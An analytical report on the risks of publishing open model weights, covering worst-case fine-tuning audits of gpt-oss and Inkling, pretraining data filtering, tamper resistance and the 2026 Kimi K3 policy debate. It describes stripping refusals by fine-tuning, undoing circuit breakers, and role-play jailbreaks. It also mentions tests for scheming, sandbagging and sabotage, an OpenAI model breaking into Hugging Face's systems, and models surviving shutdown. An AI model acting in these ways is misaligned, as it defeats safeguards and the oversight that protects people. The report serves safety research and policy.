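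Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers, typically saying Mythos made them four times as productive. He was sceptical, partly because an earlier study found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. If the staff were right, Anthropic may already have passed the threshold.

These estimates are also old. Closed models have improved much since April, and by December the best open-weight model was only about three months behind, so an open model may have passed this threshold. Greenblatt expected rapid change. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), he nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30 per cent.

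The public evidence on whether models can replicate themselves is indirect. A model that spreads by itself would probably need to break into computers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity shrinking. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, still placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. The two institutes did not test whether Kimi K3 could copy itself, pay for computers or survive attempts to shut it down. The closed OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer did part of what replication requires, but a model that breaks in once may not be able to sustain itself for months.

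**New weapons.** The trials with novices are weak evidence about this threshold, since most tested whether people could follow or plan known procedures. A better test would give experienced biologists a research problem without a published solution and measure how much faster they solved it with AI. This would be hard to do safely with dangerous pathogens, but researchers could use harmless organisms.

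In 2025 Greenblatt gave another reason not to campaign: he thought it somewhat unlikely that large companies or governments would want to keep publishing models above these thresholds. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) supports part of this. It attributes current releases to temporary conditions, including heavy investment, light regulation and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead, and expresses doubt that a Chinese laboratory would publish a model that beat theirs. But a laboratory that trails by three months still has reasons to publish, and its models could cross each threshold about three months after the closed ones do.

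## Worst-case tests before release, from gpt-oss to Inkling

A developer has to find out whether a model has crossed a danger threshold before publishing its weights, because a release cannot be undone. The easiest test is to give the finished model harmful requests and count the refusals. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3, two earlier open-weight families, estimated possible harm this way. The test predicts fairly well how the model will respond to ordinary users, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do after someone downloads the weights and trains the refusals away.

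OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how misleading the count can be. The released version scored zero on a set of long written questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI's researchers had altered scored above 20 per cent, their approximate figure for human experts.

That alteration is an example of worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer modifies the model the way an attacker could, before anyone outside has the weights. Some of the extra training removes refusals, which reveals what the model already knows. The rest tries to make the model better at dangerous work, as a skilled and well-funded group might. The developer keeps the altered copy private, tests it, and bases its release decision on how capable the copy became.

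### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model on 5 August 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful extra help towards making a known biological threat. OpenAI could not enforce filters or account bans on downloaded weights, so a High result would have made it very hard to publish the model under the framework.

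*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI looked for such a result in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers left out the framework's third category, the ability to speed up AI research, because they thought that gpt-oss was far from the threshold and that a little more training would not get it there.

They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker mainly lacks OpenAI's expertise, and money is probably not the obstacle. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour, excluding failed experiments and staff.

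The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. The researchers used a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests.

| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about making biological weapons | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above |
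| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The altered model scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, but on four further tests run by SecureBio it did about as well as o3 on average.

In cybersecurity the extra training achieved little. The altered model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). No model completed any of five simulated break-ins to computer networks without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from problems unrelated to hacking knowledge, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

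OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. It compared the model with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four in biology, but often by small margins, and it was clearly better only on TroubleshootingBench. The researchers had not fine-tuned the other models or given them the same tools, so the tests probably underestimated them. With that help, the other models would come closer to gpt-oss, which strengthens the conclusion that it would add little.

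OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, and the study contributed to the company's decision to release the model. The margin in biology may have been thin. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, described o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can spot mistakes in laboratory procedures.

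### What the reviewers were asked

Before publication, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft, details of the training data and an hour with the researchers. The draft's preliminary results came from a different model, o4-mini.

OpenAI told the reviewers that it would consider suggestions for additional tests or for ways to draw out more dangerous abilities, provided they concerned catastrophic risk and it could carry them out in 14 working days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider groups richer than the imagined attacker. For example, a biology company might retrain the model extensively for honest purposes and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse.

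The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI reports acting on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. It added training material on faulty laboratory procedures, built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that were not online, and replaced an outdated virology test. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again.

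OpenAI rejected a proposal to let the model try several approaches in every test and keep the best one, because it expected little gain. It also declined to measure how well an open model could answer the questions that closed models refuse. This measurement matters because an attacker can use a better closed model for most of a project and an open one only for the parts the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the measurement would reveal little. That is a fair point about those questions, but it also shows how different they are from a real attack.

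METR made 17 of the recommendations and considered six urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of these and part of the sixth, which was to explain what counts as High. OpenAI first answered that it weighs test scores, threats and safeguards together. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders therefore know that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not what scores would have led OpenAI to keep the weights private.

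METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. METR did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR published the account on 23 October, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the weights.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Inkling accepts text, images and sound. It has 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b.

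Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the assessment. The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, harmful requests more generally, and harmful prompts in 17 languages that it had paired with innocent look-alikes. Inkling's results resembled those of other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also had early access:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
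| Scale AI | Breaches of the company's rules for the model's behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with cyberattacks |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model recognises that someone is testing it |

The subjects range more widely than in OpenAI's study, whose worst-case tests included nothing like Apollo's work. Scale AI's and Handshake AI's subjects matter a great deal to people who will chat with Inkling, but they concern the model as shipped. FAR.AI's subject is closest to the fear that released weights will help attackers.

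Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find out how dangerous Inkling could become. It concluded from all these tests that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. This may well be right, but it is harder to check than OpenAI's conclusion, because the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions versions with weakened refusals but gives no scores for them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found the card much shorter than he expected from American laboratories.

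The card does give scores for the unaltered model. On the adversarial part of a safety test called FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0. Removing both models' refusals would probably erase most of that difference. The company also admits that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests phrased as role-play. It sensibly recommends that businesses put filters around the model, but an attacker will not use them.

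### Widening access in stages

When deciding whether to publish a model, Thinking Machines considers whether the people who would have to cope with misuse are ready, because it does not think testing the model is enough. It cites the example of Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them. If everyone got such a model on the same day, attackers could use it on systems that nobody had yet repaired. But defenders need a capable model to prepare well, and each person who gets access might misuse it.

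The company responds by widening access in stages, choosing at each stage the most open option that the evidence supports. It names three options that are less open than publishing the weights.

- **Monitored access.** People use the model only through the developer's service, which logs what they do.
- **Hosted fine-tuning.** Customers adapt the model to their own needs without receiving the file. Thinking Machines already sells a service of this kind, called Tinker.
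- **Vetted defenders.** The developer checks who people are and gives access to those who protect systems, so that they can find and repair flaws.

A customer can use hosted fine-tuning to train away a model's refusals, but the developer can inspect the fine-tuning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an AI system that examines a customer's training data, among other evidence, and showed that it can detect harmful fine-tuning before anyone uses the resulting model. (Schulman works at Thinking Machines.) Attackers can make detection harder by choosing training examples that each look innocent. A developer that becomes suspicious can still withhold the altered model, but it cannot do so when people fine-tune on their own computers.

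Staged release probably suits cybersecurity better than biology. A software company that learns of a flaw a month early can fix it in that month, but few defences against a pandemic improve so quickly. Monitoring can also miss careful attackers, who can wait for the weights if they expect them to be published soon. Finding little misuse during a trial period is therefore weak evidence that there will be little after publication.

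Thinking Machines set out this plan on 31 July, when Inkling's weights had been public for 16 days. Its smaller model, Inkling-Small, came closer to a staged release. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company previewed it alongside Inkling and promised the weights after testing. The company released them on 30 July. It argues that stages have to move quickly because AI does, or what defenders learn will be out of date. The two weeks between preview and release were quick, but they left outsiders little time to design a study and act on the result.

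### "No worse than what is already public"

Both companies relied partly on a comparison with models people could already download. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model that adds no risk only deprives honest users of it.

The rule causes problems when many developers apply it in turn. Suppose that experts score 60 on a test of dangerous knowledge and the best public model scores 40. The test is noisy, so researchers treat differences of less than 4 points as meaningless. A developer publishes a model that scores 43 and truthfully reports that it is not measurably more dangerous than what is already public. The next developer compares its own model with that one and publishes it with a score of 46.

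| Release | Best public score before | New model's score | Increase over the best public model | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 43 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 46 | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 49 | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 52 | 55 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 55 | 58 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 58 | 61 | 3 | 21 |

By the seventh release, anyone can download a model that beats the experts, and every developer has followed the rule. The first developer would have broken the same rule by publishing a model that scored 61.

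The baseline rose in this way while OpenAI was still assessing gpt-oss. SecureBio had found the altered model generally stronger than DeepSeek's R1-0528. When Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with the altered model. This supported OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models in biology, although gpt-oss itself had not become any safer.

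The change over the following year was much larger. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, OpenAI reported in August 2025 that gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4 per cent and o3 scored 69.1. In July 2026 Thinking Machines reported 77.6 per cent for Inkling and about 80 for three Chinese open-weight models. The companies may have run the test differently, and it doesn't measure danger. But if dangerous abilities have risen at a roughly similar rate, a model could now be well above o3, the comparison that reassured OpenAI in 2025, and still add nothing to the abilities already publicly available.

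Opinions about size have also shifted. When gpt-oss came out, the commentary *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* welcomed OpenAI's decision to stop at 120 billion parameters, arguing that smaller models carry less risk of misuse. A year later, Thinking Machines published a model eight times as large and accurately described it as behind the frontier.

Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. A developer that publishes weights can thus help raise the baseline that the next developer will cite. Defenders of the rule usually argue that the other models are already available, which assumes that one release does not help bring about the next.

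The developers acknowledge at least part of the problem. Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make existing abilities easier to misuse. This check is useful because two models with the same test scores can differ in how much they help a beginner. It does not address the rising baseline, however, since it still concerns what one model adds to the others. The company also considers whether society is ready, which comes closer to addressing it. A rise of 21 points might be harmless if defences had improved by as much, but nobody has a good way to measure that.

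Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could push public models to High or beyond without any one of them making a clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's High threshold is in principle an absolute limit, because it doesn't change when a competitor publishes a model. But once a rival has published a model above the limit, a developer that respects it gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents little harm. Developers could avoid this only by keeping to roughly the same limit.

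### What an audit can miss

Tests can reveal a model's dangerous abilities but cannot rule them out. OpenAI's researchers had fairly small training sets, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model simple tools. A cleverer attacker might get the model to do more. OpenAI therefore describes its hacking scores as likely lower bounds.

Repeated attempts can partly make up for a model's lack of skill. OpenAI counted a hacking puzzle as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would solve 75 per cent of the professional-level puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone looking for flaws in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system would probably get caught long before then.

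An audit also tests a model only with the methods available at the time, while the weights remain in use indefinitely. Other people will later write better software around the model, find better ways to train it, and combine it with newer models. A developer can repeat its worst-case tests a year later, and the results might help defenders, but it can no longer withdraw the weights.

Developers usually choose who examines their models, what the examiners may look at and how long they have. An organisation that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be gentle, even if nobody asks it to be. METR's published complaint about OpenAI's thresholds is evidence that examiners can still be critical. METR suggested that developers publish concrete thresholds before testing begins, or at least show them to outside reviewers, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the scores. Once the weights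 are published, anyone with enough computing power can test the model without the developer's permission, but by then it is too late to prevent the release.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test, so Apollo's examination of Inkling covered this possibility. Worst-case fine-tuning offers some protection against a model that hides its abilities, because the model would have to keep failing on purpose while being trained to succeed at dangerous tasks. It offers much less protection against harmful things a model might tend to do when left alone. For example, making a model as good as possible at biology reveals almost nothing about whether it would sabotage its users' work.

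Even a perfect audit would leave a developer with a hard choice if the result was bad. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open-weight models might reach High if AI kept improving at a similar pace. They thought safe release would then probably require new methods, such as making models resist harmful fine-tuning, as well as better defences in society at large. Casper and colleagues caution that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so building in resistance can at most make removing them slow and expensive.

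## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Safety fine-tuning usually leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. A developer that plans to publish a model could instead remove the dangerous material from the pretraining data. If someone later trained away the refusals, the model would still lack the knowledge to answer dangerous requests.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by training language models from scratch, which few researchers outside companies can afford. The team came from EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and had a $476,000 computing contract for pretraining. EleutherAI still favours open weights. Its *Deep Ignorance* blog post argues that researchers had mostly tried to adapt safeguards from closed models, and that users can remove these safeguards by fine-tuning, sometimes by accident.

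### The filter

As a stand-in for actual weapons instructions, the researchers filtered out harmless background knowledge in fields such as virology that someone making a biological weapon would probably need. A public test called WMDP-Bio measures this knowledge with 1,273 multiple-choice questions, and its makers also supply 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

The first stage of filtering used a list of forbidden terms. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3, to search about 15,000 of the papers for technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, and kept 6,178 of these terms. A simple program then searched all 410 million pretraining documents and passed the roughly 92 per cent that contained fewer than two of the terms.

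The second stage was a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled examples to recognise the unwanted subjects. Most of the labelled documents were scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite many of them as lecture notes, news stories and exam questions, which are also found on the web. They chose a very cautious threshold, rejecting any document that the classifier gave more than about a 1 per cent probability of covering an unwanted subject.

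On a labelled test set that included web pages, the list of terms without the classifier caught 98 per cent of the documents the researchers wanted to remove, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The terms included an HIV drug and an enzyme that laboratories use in routine genetic tests.

Running both filtering stages on all the text took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors. The whole process, including training the classifier, added only 0.83 per cent to the computation needed to train one model.

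### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained each model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The last 50 billion came from a mixture with more science. The design and settings stayed the same, so differences between the models should come from the filtering. The "strong" filter used only the list of terms. The "weak" filter also used the classifier in the last stage, which kept some harmless documents that the list alone would have removed.

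A model can score 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio just by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, they had the model rate each answer separately, so that it could not compare them. Random guessing scores about 25 per cent on either version.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
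|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | None | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, last stage | None | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Unwanted biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Unwanted biology, answers rated separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering lowered their scores to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the weak filter removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, as the researchers suspect, but some may be real knowledge.

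Filtering did little harm to general ability. The weak filter seems to have raised the average score, but nearly all of that gain came from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Scores on the other three tests barely changed. These tests would not reveal every loss, however. For a hospital that wanted a model to discuss HIV drugs, the missing documents might affect the model's answers more than they affect its score on a test of general knowledge.

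### How much retraining the filter withstood

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the papers the filter was meant to exclude, for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The models' scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. It worked about as well as filtering until someone changed the weights. A little fine-tuning on the biology papers brought the knowledge back. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also brought it back, but had no effect on the filtered models.

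The barrier is still low in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the text each model had learned from, and the fine-tuning took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They are more hopeful that good material will be hard to collect, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing the test questions, which an attacker would not need. Nobody knows how good the material has to be.

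EleutherAI therefore calls the filtered models resistant to tampering, not robust, and hopes that resistance is enough against people with little data. Casper went further in a statement published by the University of Oxford (2025), saying the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, because further training did raise the scores. The study measured answers to test questions, not what an attacker could do, so it can't confirm Greenblatt's guess that removing virology would cut the risk to a half or a third.

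### Information in the prompt

A model trained without dangerous information can still use that information if it appears in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summary, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when both were given it. A search tool could supply the same information.

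Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely solved this problem, because the model failed to answer correctly even when given the answer. The combination also resisted some other attempts to draw out knowledge better than either defence alone. But fine-tuning can remove circuit breaking, and none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

In 2025 the researchers played down this weakness in a footnote, reasoning that a person with a search tool could find the information without the model. One task in Zhang and colleagues' trial fits that view, since AI gave novices no advantage once everybody had the key paper, though the researchers had doubts about the task. O'Brien (2026) no longer accepts the footnote's reasoning, writing on LessWrong in the autumn that it relied too much on the chatbots of the time. O'Brien gave programming as a counterexample,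 as someone who knows how to code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock.

O'Brien also worried that the study was too optimistic and that companies would treat filtering as a complete solution. A complete solution would also have to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material that someone gives it.

Filtering may still reduce what a model can do with a search tool. Human experts find answers in their own field more easily than novices because they know what to look for and can recognise a bad source. Casper and colleagues think the same could apply to language models, but knew of no direct test on large models.

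The weakness can be an advantage for closed models, because a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive biology only when a vetted scientist is using it.

### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer with a finished model would have to start again. Two other approaches can be applied to a finished model. Unlearning is further training meant to erase chosen knowledge. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards hard to undo, for example by simulating harmful fine-tuning and adjusting the weights so that such fine-tuning is less effective.

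Neither has held up well. The inventors of these methods often report that the methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers tested them, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps, and many failed within dozens. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

This makes filtering look at least ten times better, but the comparison is rough because studies use different models, data and step sizes, and O'Brien and colleagues tested their own filter. They also left out one well-known tamper-resistant method because it was expensive to run and unreliable. But later work supports their result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two 2026 studies that found undoing filtering took orders of magnitude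 more fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a filtered model false biology, reasoning that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. They had Claude rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and often raised the model's score on the test. The researchers suspect the fake papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

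In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success by acting during pretraining. They filtered out medical text and periodically adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting it. Restoring the knowledge to a model with 1 billion parameters would take more than 20 times as much medical text as it would after filtering alone. This is a large gain, but the model was small, the subject was ordinary medicine, and a model trained this way can still use information from a medical paper in its prompt.

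### Where filtering can work

Filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text, such as much of virology. Facts about how a particular virus behaves come from experiments, and a model that wasn't trained on the results usually can't infer them.

Filtering works less well on general tendencies than on dangerous knowledge. Other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request, and that having seen bad behaviour in training may help it recognise and avoid such behaviour. This explanation fits the results, but they offer it as a guess.

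Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole scientific field from the training data can produce a lasting safeguard, but removing only a niche topic within a field does not seem to. This would be inconvenient for developers, who want to remove as little as possible.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) addresses part of this problem by filtering individual tokens. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents also removes useful text.

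Hacking is probably the hardest case, because a security flaw is a kind of programming error. A model that can analyze what a program does can often find ways it might go wrong, even if its training data included no hacking manuals. Removing enough code to prevent this would make the model bad at ordinary programming, which is one of the main reasons people pay for AI.

Moonshot AI tried a milder version with Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and practice tasks but kept general coding. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 for a similar version without these measures. It therefore failed twice as often, but still did better than its predecessor. O'Brien called the results pretty weak.

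Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it had already learned whatever K3's pretraining text taught about hacking, and Moonshot's experiment provides little evidence of what filtering from the start of training could do. The 9.5-point difference also doesn't show how much of the lost skill a user could restore by fine-tuning.

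O'Brien still thinks it is worth trying to filter hacking material out of the training data, partly because of the risk of losing control of a model. Many plans for containing an untrustworthy model rely on computer security, so a model that knew less about breaking into systems would be easier to contain. A post on O'Brien's LessWrong page adds that, without filtering, future models will learn from detailed accounts of how an OpenAI model got into Hugging Face's systems.

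A commenter on the same page had a more basic objection. They thought a clever enough model could reconstruct the missing knowledge from general science, and saw no way to prevent this without also removing the reasoning that makes the model useful. This is more worrying for chemistry, where much can be worked out from general principles, than for facts that only an experiment can reveal. It also becomes more worrying as models improve.

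Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody knows whether the results would hold at that size. If a training set contained a million unwanted documents, a filter that caught 98.2 per cent of them would miss 18,000, about three-quarters as many as the 24,453 papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining. A larger model might learn more from the missed documents. But Rathi and Radford, who tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models.

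### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in five areas. These are some of them:

| Area | An unsolved problem |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Predicting when a model will learn a dangerous ability from text that looks harmless |
| Resisting tampering | Stopping a model from using dangerous information in its prompt, even after fine-tuning |
| Testing altered models | Deciding which alterations to test, since compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken safeguards |
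| Staged release | Keeping part of a model on the developer's servers without letting users reconstruct that part |
| Tracking released models | Marking weights so that people can identify a model after others have altered it |

Some safety researchers are not sure that tamper resistance can ever be a serious obstacle. Thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost an attacker only tens of dollars, so the difficulty of an attack could depend entirely on how hard the fine-tuning data is to get. Filtering is also risky for developers, who may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run. *Deep Ignorance* also used an English collection, while web text comes in many languages.

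### Whether developers filter

Many developers now do some filtering, but few explain it. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six sets of documentation mentioned choosing training data for safety. Those for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 devoted one to three sentences to it, those for gpt-oss and two others devoted a paragraph, and only the one for IBM's Granite 3.3 had a dedicated section. The other four, including those for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, did not mention it, though the developers may have filtered without saying so. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training.

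OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that the company's own researchers found the filter ineffective. Anthropic's research, by contrast, produced results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. The difference is hard to explain because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they removed it. EleutherAI attributes this secrecy to competition and the fear of copyright lawsuits.

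Newer releases have not gone much further. For Beam, Reflection AI removed sexually explicit content and sensitive personal information, but put off filters for specific kinds of harm until future models. Developers of biological models, which work with genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have been more willing to leave out dangerous data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins.

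Outsiders mostly have to trust developers' statements about what they left out of the training data. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it had excluded a certain kind of data without revealing the rest. Casper and colleagues say that producing this proof for a model with billions of parameters would currently take far too much computation.

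## Kimi K3 and whether open weights speed up the race

Audits and data filtering are meant to limit misuse and do nothing to keep open models from speeding up the AI race. EleutherAI's critics feared that acceleration in 2022, when open models were far behind closed ones. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came within a few months of the best closed models. Over the next two weeks, chip makers, AI companies and more than a thousand laboratory employees published open letters about what should happen next.

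### Two weeks in July

On 16 July Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked it third, behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Interconnects said it was clearly the strongest open model so far. That week Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source. Days later Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models on its own cloud service, said it would publish the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model.

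Kimi K3 was less impressive in practice. After a week, Semafor judged it far behind the top models at finding security flaws, and found that it saved little money because it used so many tokens. Clark, by now a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to standard tests in a way that somewhat weakened its other abilities.

American officials were already considering restrictions on Chinese models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the options included sanctions on laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

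In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, a group of 25 companies and organisations asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights make AI cheaper, keep the market competitive and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they thought that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They did not mention biological weapons or AI systems escaping human control, or say how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private.

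The number of signatories had grown to 235 by early August, as Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development*. Many had an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips for running downloaded models, Microsoft and Dell supply the computers, Hugging Face distributes the weights, and Meta, Mistral and Reflection AI have published their own. The commercial interest is less obvious for OpenAI and Google, which also signed but earn their money mainly from closed models. However, both also publish smaller open-weight models and might not want a precedent for government control over releases.

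Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He said barring American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition without stopping any attacker. He asked instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared the reverse in biology, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute.

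These measures would also help Anthropic, whose models other developers want to distil. A mandatory test could effectively ban some open models. If testers assumed that users would strip out the safeguards, a developer might be able to sell a dangerous model as a monitored service but not publish its weights. Amodei left that question to the results of testing. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, called the company's statement ambiguous, because it praised open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" when the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

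Anthropic had recently argued against restrictions on its own models. In June, export controls led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and Fortune (2026) reports that they stayed off for several weeks. Anthropic objected that other companies' models had the same capability. The Next Web pointed out that this was also the argument in the open-weights letter, since restricting one group of models takes a capability away only from people who obey the rules. The comparison is partly fair, but a government that wrongly permits a closed model can still have it switched off later, unlike an open one.

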